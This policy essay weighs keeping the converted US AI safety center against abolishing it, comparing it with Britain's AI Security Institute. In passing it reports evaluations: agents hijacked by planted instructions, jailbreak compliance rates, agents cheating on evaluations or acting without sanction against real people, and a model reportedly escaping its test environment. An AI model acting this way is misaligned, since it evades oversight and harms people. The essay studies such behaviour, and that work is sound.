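# Whether a converted AI safety body is better than abolishing it

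## What is the choice between converting an AI safety body and abolishing it?

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to *Approach to Evaluations*, published by the British institute (UK AISI), a number of countries and the leading AI companies agreed at the summit that it was important to work together on testing the next generation of models. The European Union, Canada, Singapore and Australia now have counterparts.

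*Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes the American institute's goal as helping federal officials evaluate and understand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Without such an office, an official who wants to know what a new model can do has little choice but to ask the company that sells it.

Most of an AI safety institute's work is testing models before their release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. A company voluntarily agrees to give the institute access, and the staff try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, then tell the company what they found. The American body (the US center, for short) has had three names, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Institutes also write guidance and make tools for other testers.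 In June 2026, UK AISI released part of the software it uses for evaluations and a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks.

The main thing they lack is the power to compel anyone. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that no AI company or other federal office has a legal duty to listen to the US center. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. The American government can restrain a model when it wants to, but its testers cannot. The Commerce Department, which houses the center, imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The center had apparently tested the technology days before, but by Transformer's account its findings had little influence, and people with influence over the president settled the matter among themselves.

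### Conversion and hollowing

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the name changed again to include "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026, after an executive order on terminology (Open Magazine, 2026). Neither government closed its institute. Political scientists have terms for this kind of partly visible change. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that scholars tended to understate such change, or to treat all of it as minor adjustment that keeps an existing system going.

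*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) takes four types from that earlier work and sorts them by what happens to the old rules. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, as markets in China have slowly overtaken state-controlled arrangements. In layering, new rules join the old ones. For example, a legislature adds a voucher scheme to an existing school system, and the vouchers gradually undermine the neighbourhood schools. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law.

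Conversion means keeping an institution but turning it to purposes its founders did not have in mind. Hacker and colleagues use the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress passed it to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade too, so the same text was used against unions.

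An AI testing body could undergo any of the four. A new agency might take over its work (displacement), or ministers might add the inspection of foreign models to its duties (layering). Its tests might stay the same while models outgrew them (drift), which can happen through inattention alone. Real cases mix the types, and Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, criticised the literature for offering too little help in telling them apart by observation. The US center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this difficulty. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to the same page, the center is also industry's main contact point in government and is responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary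 regulation" of American technology abroad. Conversion is a matter of degree here, since much of the center's first purpose survives alongside others that could conflict with it.

Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where defenders of the old purpose have few means of blocking change and the rules leave officials wide discretion. Both conditions held for the US institute, which was based on a departmental decision and had no statute of its own. Before the renaming, the Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that another such decision could change the institute's scope or abolish it. But the same conditions would also make the US center easy to convert back, since officials can use their discretion to strengthen a body too. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, began with a law that opponents had deliberately made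 weak, and its officials, together with civil rights groups and the courts, turned it into a strong one.

Hollowing means that a government cuts a body's staff, money, leadership or freedom to publish but leaves its formal tasks alone. Hollowing and conversion can happen separately. UK AISI took a new name, and Tech Brew (2025) relayed reports that the language on its website had changed, but it has almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff. The US institute came close to being hollowed out without being converted in February 2025, when Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees, who made up nearly all its staff. If the firings had gone through, the institute would have kept its full formal mission but had almost no one to carry it out.

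By 2026 the US center had both a changed mission and a weakened ability to do its work. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, although by November NIST's page listed one on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The two problems need different remedies. Money and permission to publish will restore a weakened body whose purpose is sound, but they may only help a body with the wrong purpose pursue it more effectively.

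### Four outcomes and one yardstick

A government with a converted body can leave it as it is, with whatever testing it still does. It can abolish the body, including its staff, budget and name, without replacing it. It can abolish the body and build a replacement, perhaps in another department and with legal powers. Or it can keep the body and restore its first purpose. Senator Budd's office (2026) leaned towards restoration in June 2026, when it argued for publishing model assessments openly on the ground that this helps the whole research community.

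The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before a House committee in summer 2026, would codify the US center's duties by writing them into law. This would make the center harder to abolish. Because those duties are roughly its current ones, it would also make the conversion harder to undo.

Here, the better outcome is the one in which effective scrutiny of dangerous AI comes sooner and works better. Scrutiny is effective when competent people examine a model in time and somebody with the power to act takes notice. Evaluations that nobody heeds therefore score badly, as does an excellent agency that opens only after an accident. Speed and quality can conflict, since a weak body offers some testing now and a successor might offer stronger testing some years later. Savings to the taxpayer and the competitiveness of American firms count only where they affect scrutiny.

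By this measure, almost anyone worried about AI would rank a restored institute, or a well-built successor, above a converted one. But closing a converted body does not produce a successor, so this ranking does little to settle whether to close it. The US center is a disappointment compared with the institute its founders planned, but unlike an empty office, it has skilled staff and a record of testing models before their public release. Whether conversion is better than abolition depends on which alternative is realistic, and people who disagree about conversion are often comparing it with different alternatives.

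Closing the body is better than keeping it only if a good replacement is likely enough and near enough to justify the gap in between, or if the converted body damages scrutiny so much that having no body would be an improvement. As of July 2026, the first condition looked hard to meet in Washington. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million for the center, but nobody had introduced it, and its clause overriding state AI laws put off most Democrats. House members who tried to raise the center's funding through the smaller bill ran into a $20 million ceiling. A Congress that struggles to enlarge an existing office is unlikely to create a new one. Even the ambitious plans in circulation, such as moving the center out of NIST or having it license outside auditors, start from the existing body.

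### The argument for keeping the body

Put as premises, the case runs:

1. Effective scrutiny of frontier models requires legal authority to do the work, expert staff, access to AI companies' models and a base from which a later government can expand.
2. These are slow and costly to rebuild once a government has let them go.
3. Conversion preserves a useful share of them, and abolition loses most of them.
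4. Some later government, or the same one after a fright, will probably want them.
5. Keeping the converted body therefore brings effective scrutiny sooner than closing it.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gave the fullest argument for keeping the US AI Safety Institute in *On the US AI Safety Institute* in early 2025. Ball opposes heavy regulation and thought the Biden administration had made "AI safety" far too broad by including misinformation and algorithmic bias. But he argued that the institute had outstanding technical staff and testing agreements with the leading companies, and that it studied risks any government ought to understand. If the administration closed it, the government would have to replace that ability almost immediately, and Ball saw no point in doing so. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* urged the new administration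 to work with Congress to continue the institute's technical work. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune in 2025 that eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive.

All of them were defending the institute before its conversion. Their reasons apply to the converted body only to the extent that it kept the institute's staff, access and mission, so premise 3 needs separate evidence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation did welcome the converted body in June 2025, describing it in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has since set out to put the body into law.

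Later events support premise 4. By May 2026, an administration that had come to office scorning AI oversight was considering tests of advanced models before release because Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed it. The US center still existed and signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. There is less support for premise 3, because the White House largely made its decisions without the center even after demand for scrutiny returned.

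### The argument for closing it

The opposing case needs a longer chain:

1. A safety body earns a reputation through careful testing and the standing of its staff.
2. That reputation outlives the scrutiny behind it, because outsiders see the body's existence more easily than they see the quality of its work.
3. Governments and companies can then point to the body in defence of policies and products it has not examined.
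4. Policies that deserve a challenge escape it, and pressure for stronger rules fades.
5. Closing the body would expose the gap and let that pressure build.
6. Closing it therefore brings effective scrutiny sooner than keeping it.

A remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, shows how premise 3 might work. In May 2026 he said of a possible executive order that future models should reach the public once "proven safe", like a drug that has passed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, but the US center has no power to refuse a model. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, also told Goldman that vetting a model does not guarantee a secure system. A listener who took the comparison literally would greatly overestimate what the testing can deliver. The step from there to premise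 5 is the weakest in the argument, because an empty office might provoke demands for a better one, or people might forget it.

Explicit calls to close a converted AI safety body seem to be very rare among people who fear AI itself. The nearest is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* by Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns with the group ControlAI against the extinction risk from superintelligence. Alfour calls the whole enterprise of outside evaluation, including UK AISI, harmful and thinks it is "plausible" to interrupt it. He thinks evaluations make sense only where a law stops companies from releasing models that fail, and no such law exists. Meanwhile, he argues, outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when its maker should have to show that it is safe. He also doubts that testers who depend on the companies for access can be independent of them.

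Alfour's objection does not depend on conversion. He would object even to a safety institute that was working as intended, and he wants regulation in its place. Premises 1 to 6 are therefore a reconstruction, closer to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1952 case for abolishing the US railway regulator than to anything AI campaigners have published. Readers who replied to Alfour argued that it is easier for a legislature to require testing when competent testers already exist, because the law then only has to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. Ball considers the institute's lack of regulatory power an advantage and Alfour considers it a fatal flaw, while these readers saw it as a stage on the way to something stronger.

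Hostility to such bodies has come mostly from people who want less regulation. Paul Winfree, a former Trump White House official, argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) that Congress had never authorised the institute and that the technology companies lobbying to make it permanent had captured it. Williams, Savickas and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, cited the institute as a case of executive "mission creep". Neither explicitly demanded closure, and Winfree asked Congress only to refuse to codify the institute. Winfree and Alfour make much the same complaint about closeness to industry but want opposite remedies. An alliance with opponents of regulation would be risky for safety campaigners, since officials who close a testing body because they think AI needs less oversight have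 no reason to build a better one.

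## What did the American and British institutes keep and lose after conversion?

The case for keeping a converted body depends on how much of the old one survives. In the United States, the Commerce Department rewrote the institute's mandate in 2025 but left most of its testing work in place. In 2026 the White House removed a director, restricted what the staff could publish and kept them out of meetings. The center lost more through these actions than through the new mandate. Britain's renaming of its institute looked similar, but the institute kept nearly all its work.

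### The American mandate, task by task

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. In May 2024 the Commerce Department released a strategic vision for the institute based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department also hoped that societies that "uphold human rights, safety, and trust" would write the international rules for AI. The institute drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. According to NIST's news archive, the institute also ran two pre-deployment tests with UK AISI in late 2024, and an international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco.

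Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the conversion on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security". The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have six tasks, compared below with the earlier work.

| Area of work | AI Safety Institute, to early 2025 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Change |
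|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Pre-deployment tests, two of them with UK AISI | Unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept, in narrower terms |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Guidance | Drafts on evaluating and reducing risks | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, with "security" for "safety" |
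| Foreign models | No stated task | Assessing rivals' systems, their spread, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Other governments | A network of safety institutes | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards | Redirected |
| Safety as the stated aim | First principle of the 2024 vision | Absent | Dropped |

The remaining task is to coordinate tests with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, which any testing body in Washington would want to do.

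Lutnick did not list what he dropped, so it is harder to identify than what he added. The word "safety" appears in his statement only in the institute's old name. None of the six tasks covers algorithmic bias or misinformation, which the Biden administration had counted as AI safety. The examples of risk also omit loss of control, the danger that AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them. The word "demonstrable" could exclude it, since a skeptical official can always call a danger undemonstrated if it has not yet happened. In practice, the staff have had some leeway. NIST's page for the center features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is close to the core of the loss-of-control problem.

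On paper, the center kept the tests that matter most to people worried about catastrophes and lost the broader social agenda that its critics on the right disliked. Some of its new tasks are compatible with safety. Looking for backdoors in foreign models is useful work that the Biden institute might well have taken on in time. But the duty to resist foreign regulation gives a testing office a stake in a political argument that its own findings could affect. If the center found that an American model was dangerous, a foreign government could use the finding to argue for regulating it.

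The center's own summary of its priorities was further from the founding vision than Lutnick's list. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing an American model for dangerous abilities before its release fits under the fourth at best. But two people familiar with the center told Transformer in summer 2026 that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Its daily work had therefore changed less than the stated priorities suggest.

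The network that the Americans had helped to found also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, and still publishes on how to test models. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although CAISI did not exist until seven months later.

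### What the center published in its first year

The center's first large publication after the conversion, released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. President Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such studies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as American frontier models did, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get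 round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Those results would have fit the work of the old safety institute, but other parts of the study reflect the new mandate. The center compared prices, counted downloads, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. The tests look sound, but Lutnick used them to advertise American products, summarizing the results as "American AI dominates". The tests provided little information about how dangerous those products might be.

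Two more evaluations followed the same pattern. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Between the two evaluations, CAISI also published guidance on the statistics of evaluations, reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and agreed to help the General Services Administration test AI products that federal agencies buy.

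NIST's archive contains no evaluation devoted to an American model published after the joint tests of late 2024. Later studies include American models only as a baseline for measuring Chinese ones. The staff reported what they learned about unreleased American models to the companies and to officials. The public had therefore lost access to the center's most important work well before anyone in the White House told the center to stop publishing.

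### The White House steps in

In April 2026 the center was to get a new director, Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department gave the conservative Daily Signal a milder account, saying Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department "decided to move in a different direction" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On either account, the center was left without a director who had worked inside the leading laboratories, at a time when Anthropic's Mythos model had made Washington anxious about AI-assisted hacking.

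On 5 May the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the news as a sharp change of course by the administration. Within days the announcement disappeared from the center's website. Gold's August report for CNN, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. They also said the center was told to step back, stop communicating with the public and not meet with other agencies.

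That last restriction receives less attention than the ban on publishing, but it may have done more harm. An office with no regulatory power can only affect events by persuading those who have some, and it would normally try to do that in interagency meetings. One of Lutnick's six tasks for the center was coordinating with other agencies, so for a time the White House was preventing it from doing a job the administration had assigned to it. This was hollowing, as the previous section used the term, on top of the conversion the year before.

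Trump signed the order on 2 June, giving much of the government's cyber testing to other agencies. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Journal's account, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. The center would keep testing models internally and sharing results within government.

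Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. An acting director who also runs a large scientific agency has limited time to defend a small office within it, and a strong candidate seems unlikely to want the post after what happened to Burns.

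The second renaming, in autumn, was probably the least important of these events, though it sounds the most dramatic. It followed the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. By 30 September the new label was on NIST's long-standing general page about AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). The center's six tasks stayed as Lutnick had written them, apart from "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits about which parts of NIST it works with. Names are weak evidence of conversion, since only the first renaming came with a new mandate.

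### What "stopped publishing" means

The center still published some research after the June instruction, although many accounts have shortened that instruction to the claim that it stopped. On 17 July, about five weeks after the Journal's report, it released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rates the model's overall ability on par with a GPT model from December 2025 and its hacking ability on par with a Claude model from February 2026. NIST (2026) added that the model seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, although anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

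Six days later, CAISI and the British institute published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, in two ways. The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each step from a known flaw to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the last and most serious step, running code of its own choosing on the target machine. The most cyber-capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

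The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

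As scrutiny, this was quick and competent. The institutes published a week after the model's first release and four days before the date on which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. A company deciding whether to use Kimi K3, or a security team preparing for attacks with it, could learn something in time. But neither government had much power over the Chinese developer. The companies over which Washington does have power were the ones whose results it kept private, apart from the averages that served as a comparison. (The testers had switched off the safeguards of the American models to measure what they could do at full strength, so even those averages reveal little about the models as sold.)

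It is unclear whether the pause had ended by July or had never covered Chinese models. From July until early December, NIST's list of AI news includes guidance from the center but no further model assessments. The list omits the GLM-5.2 report, so it may omit later assessments too.

In October the center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published substantial guidance, consisting of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. NSA (2026) also announced the document under its own name, which suggests that the ban on working with other agencies had eased. According to Hale's (2026) summary, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the practices are meant for agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, especially before release or with reduced safeguards. This is work on loss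 of control, although it isn't labeled that way. The subject was timely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that summer that their models had broken into real systems.

On 24 November the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", the help a person gets from an AI model beyond what they already know. It is the central quantity in judging whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

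Results on American models have also appeared through a partner. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the center, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. When a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. Scale had signed the partnership in February 2025, before the conversion, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. In this case, a project from the safety institute survived two renamings and produced a test for one of the dangers the institute was set up to study. But Scale, which sells testing services, published the findings under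 its own name.

The June instruction therefore interrupted the center's model assessments. They resumed in July for two Chinese models and then seem to have stopped. The center's guidance continued throughout. Named public assessments of American models had already ended under the first conversion, or perhaps slightly before it.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made the first written protest on 30 June, in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, printed in full in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the National Security Agency. Budd praised the agency's expertise in cybersecurity and agreed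 with the aim of the executive order. His main example of useful published work was the study of DeepSeek, because the center had used it to warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, just over a week after Budd's letter. There is no direct evidence that the letter changed anyone's mind, though the timing suggests it might have. A 21-page study of a model released on 16 June must have been under way before Budd wrote.

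Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain that the center had no permanent director (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that the center had reportedly dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such findings where appropriate. The 2025 DeepSeek study had included them, but the Kimi K3 study covered only cyber abilities.

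Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the White House had ousted two directors, why the center had removed the agreements from its website and why it had been blocked from publishing its model reports. His letter is inconsistent on two points. It says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted Fall, and Khanna complains of blocked assessments while quoting the Kimi K3 assessment, which the center had published three weeks earlier. But his use of that assessment shows why publication matters, because a member of Congress cannot ask about the findings of a report that stays inside the government. Khanna cited the finding about weak safeguards, added a report that Kimi K3 had since escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, and asked what the department planned to do about such models.

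Both men mostly defended the work that conversion had added. They wanted the center to keep exposing the weaknesses of Chinese models, and neither made a point of asking what it had found in American ones. The China mandate has given the center supporters in both parties, which may help it survive. But those supporters could be satisfied even if the center stopped publishing about American models, which is awkward for people who want the old institute back.

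### Reporting to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the agency's story, describes two opposing views of the request. Some critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

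The fear of lost independence is reasonable, though the center had little left to lose. It answers to a commerce secretary whom the president can fire at will. Before any informal reporting line existed, the White House had already taken down an announcement and kept the staff out of meetings. An informal line could give officials earlier and more regular influence, so that they might shape a finding while the staff are still writing it. That would be worse than suppressing a finished report, because Congress would have no finished report to demand.

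The hope of greater influence also has some basis. In the summer, officials were making decisions about Mythos and Fable with little regard for the center's tests. If the new arrangement brings those tests to people who can act on them, scrutiny improves even if the public sees nothing. Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer listed such links among the reasons the British institute appears to have more influence across government.

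But the British institute also publishes its findings, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers did. They cannot do this for the American center's work on American models. The center may have gained a better hearing by giving up some candour. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center and pointed instead to a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from outside advisers. An administration that had just decided to rely on the center would not usually respond this way.

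### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced UK AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, whose work includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would also work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. But Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

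These statements are hard to reconcile unless the institute had already been doing little on bias, which was the government's position. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle maintained in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), that free speech and bias had never been at the centre of its work and that other parts of the department dealt with them. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* pointed out that the remit announced in 2023 had been wider, running from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. So the government did drop part of the remit, but apparently one on which the institute had spent little effort.

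Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Judgements of a conversion depend heavily on which dangers the observer wanted the body to examine. The British conversion removed the most relevant part of the mandate for someone mainly worried about an unfair benefits system or a discriminatory hiring tool, but almost nothing for someone mainly worried about an AI-designed pathogen.

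UK AISI kept working on the most extreme risks in its old remit. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends across two years of testing, covers the strength of models' safeguards and the risk of losing control of models, as well as cyber, chemical and biological dangers. The institute has also published findings about its own mistakes, which a body under pressure to reassure the public would have good reason to withhold. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test.

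UK AISI also publishes results for named American models, which the American center does not. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4% of its hardest set of hacking tasks, slightly more than the 68.6% solved by Anthropic's Mythos, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but no model completed a second simulation based on industrial control systems. In July UK AISI published an analysis of how far open-weight models had closed the gap in hacking ability. Transformer found that the companies' release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none, though the center may have found some that the companies did not mention.

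### Money and staff

Sources disagree about how much larger the British institute's budget is, mainly because they count the American money differently. The Associated Press put the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer counted about $15 million, made up of the $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which the center is spending over two years. It therefore put the British budget at almost six times the American one. Both calculations imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The eight-to-one ratio is the better guide to the long run because the loan will run out.

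CNN reports that the American institute has roughly 30 staff and the British institute three times as many. On these rough figures, the British institute has nearly twice as much to spend per employee, which is a large advantage for an office that must pay for computing time and compete with AI companies for staff.

This gap predates conversion. The British institute started in 2023 with a much larger budget, and the American one was poor under its old name too. Both governments dropped "safety" from the title within four months of each other, played down bias and turned towards national security, so the renamings can't explain why the institutes have since diverged so far. The governments differed in how they treated the institutes afterwards. The British government let its testers publish and gave them access to ministers, while the American government removed a director and took away much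 of its center's public voice. Both institutes count as converted, but the British one still does most of what its founders intended, while the American one does much of the same testing and has achieved far less with it.

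## What legal authority would disappear if the body were abolished?

Closing the US center would destroy very little legal authority, because Congress has never given it any of its own. Presidents and commerce secretaries decided its name, tasks and place in government, and the powers it uses belong to NIST, which would keep them. This weakens the case for keeping a converted body, which rests partly on legal authority being slow to rebuild. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to write the center into law, and if it passed, closure would destroy more legal authority. But a statute may protect a body less than it seems to. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, still exists in American law three decades after it lost its funding and staff.

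### Where the center's powers come from

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. The order did not mention a safety institute. The Commerce Department announced one two days later to do this work. The institute therefore stayed open when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick could rewrite its mandate in June 2025 without a vote in Congress. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the body's earlier agreements with AI companies also changed to fit the secretary's directives.

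Revoking Biden's order did end one real power. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models report their safety-test results to the Commerce Department. This power was the main compulsory element of the arrangement, and the institute never held it. It ended while the institute remained open, so keeping a body open does not guarantee that the powers around it survive.

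The latest renaming shows how little legal protection the center has. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) reports that the executive order of 29 September 2026 applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. If Congress had put the center's name in a statute, the order would presumably not have applied to it.

Congress has at least acknowledged the center in its spending decisions. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the spending law for fiscal 2026. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million was for expanding that work through the center. The $55 million minimum applies whether or not the center exists, and NIST could spend far less than $10 million on the center without going against the statement.

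The spending deal also required agencies to give 45 days' notice of staff cuts and to get the appropriations committees' approval before cutting the programs it lists. These requirements are the closest thing the center has to legal protection. They would slow a closure but probably not prevent one. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a committee cannot block an executive decision by itself, although agencies usually comply because the committee writes their next budget.

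This protection also has to be renewed every year. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) would raise the center's maximum to $15 million, but some of that would pay for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

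### What NIST would keep

NIST's most important AI powers come from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which added a section on AI to the agency's statute. NIST must support technical standards for trustworthy AI and a framework for managing its risks. Its director may also support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including how well people can control them, and on benchmarks for assuring safety. Lutnick left the word "safety" out of the center's mandate, but it remains in the law that governs NIST, the center's parent agency. A later NIST director could use that law to restart the old institute's work under any name.

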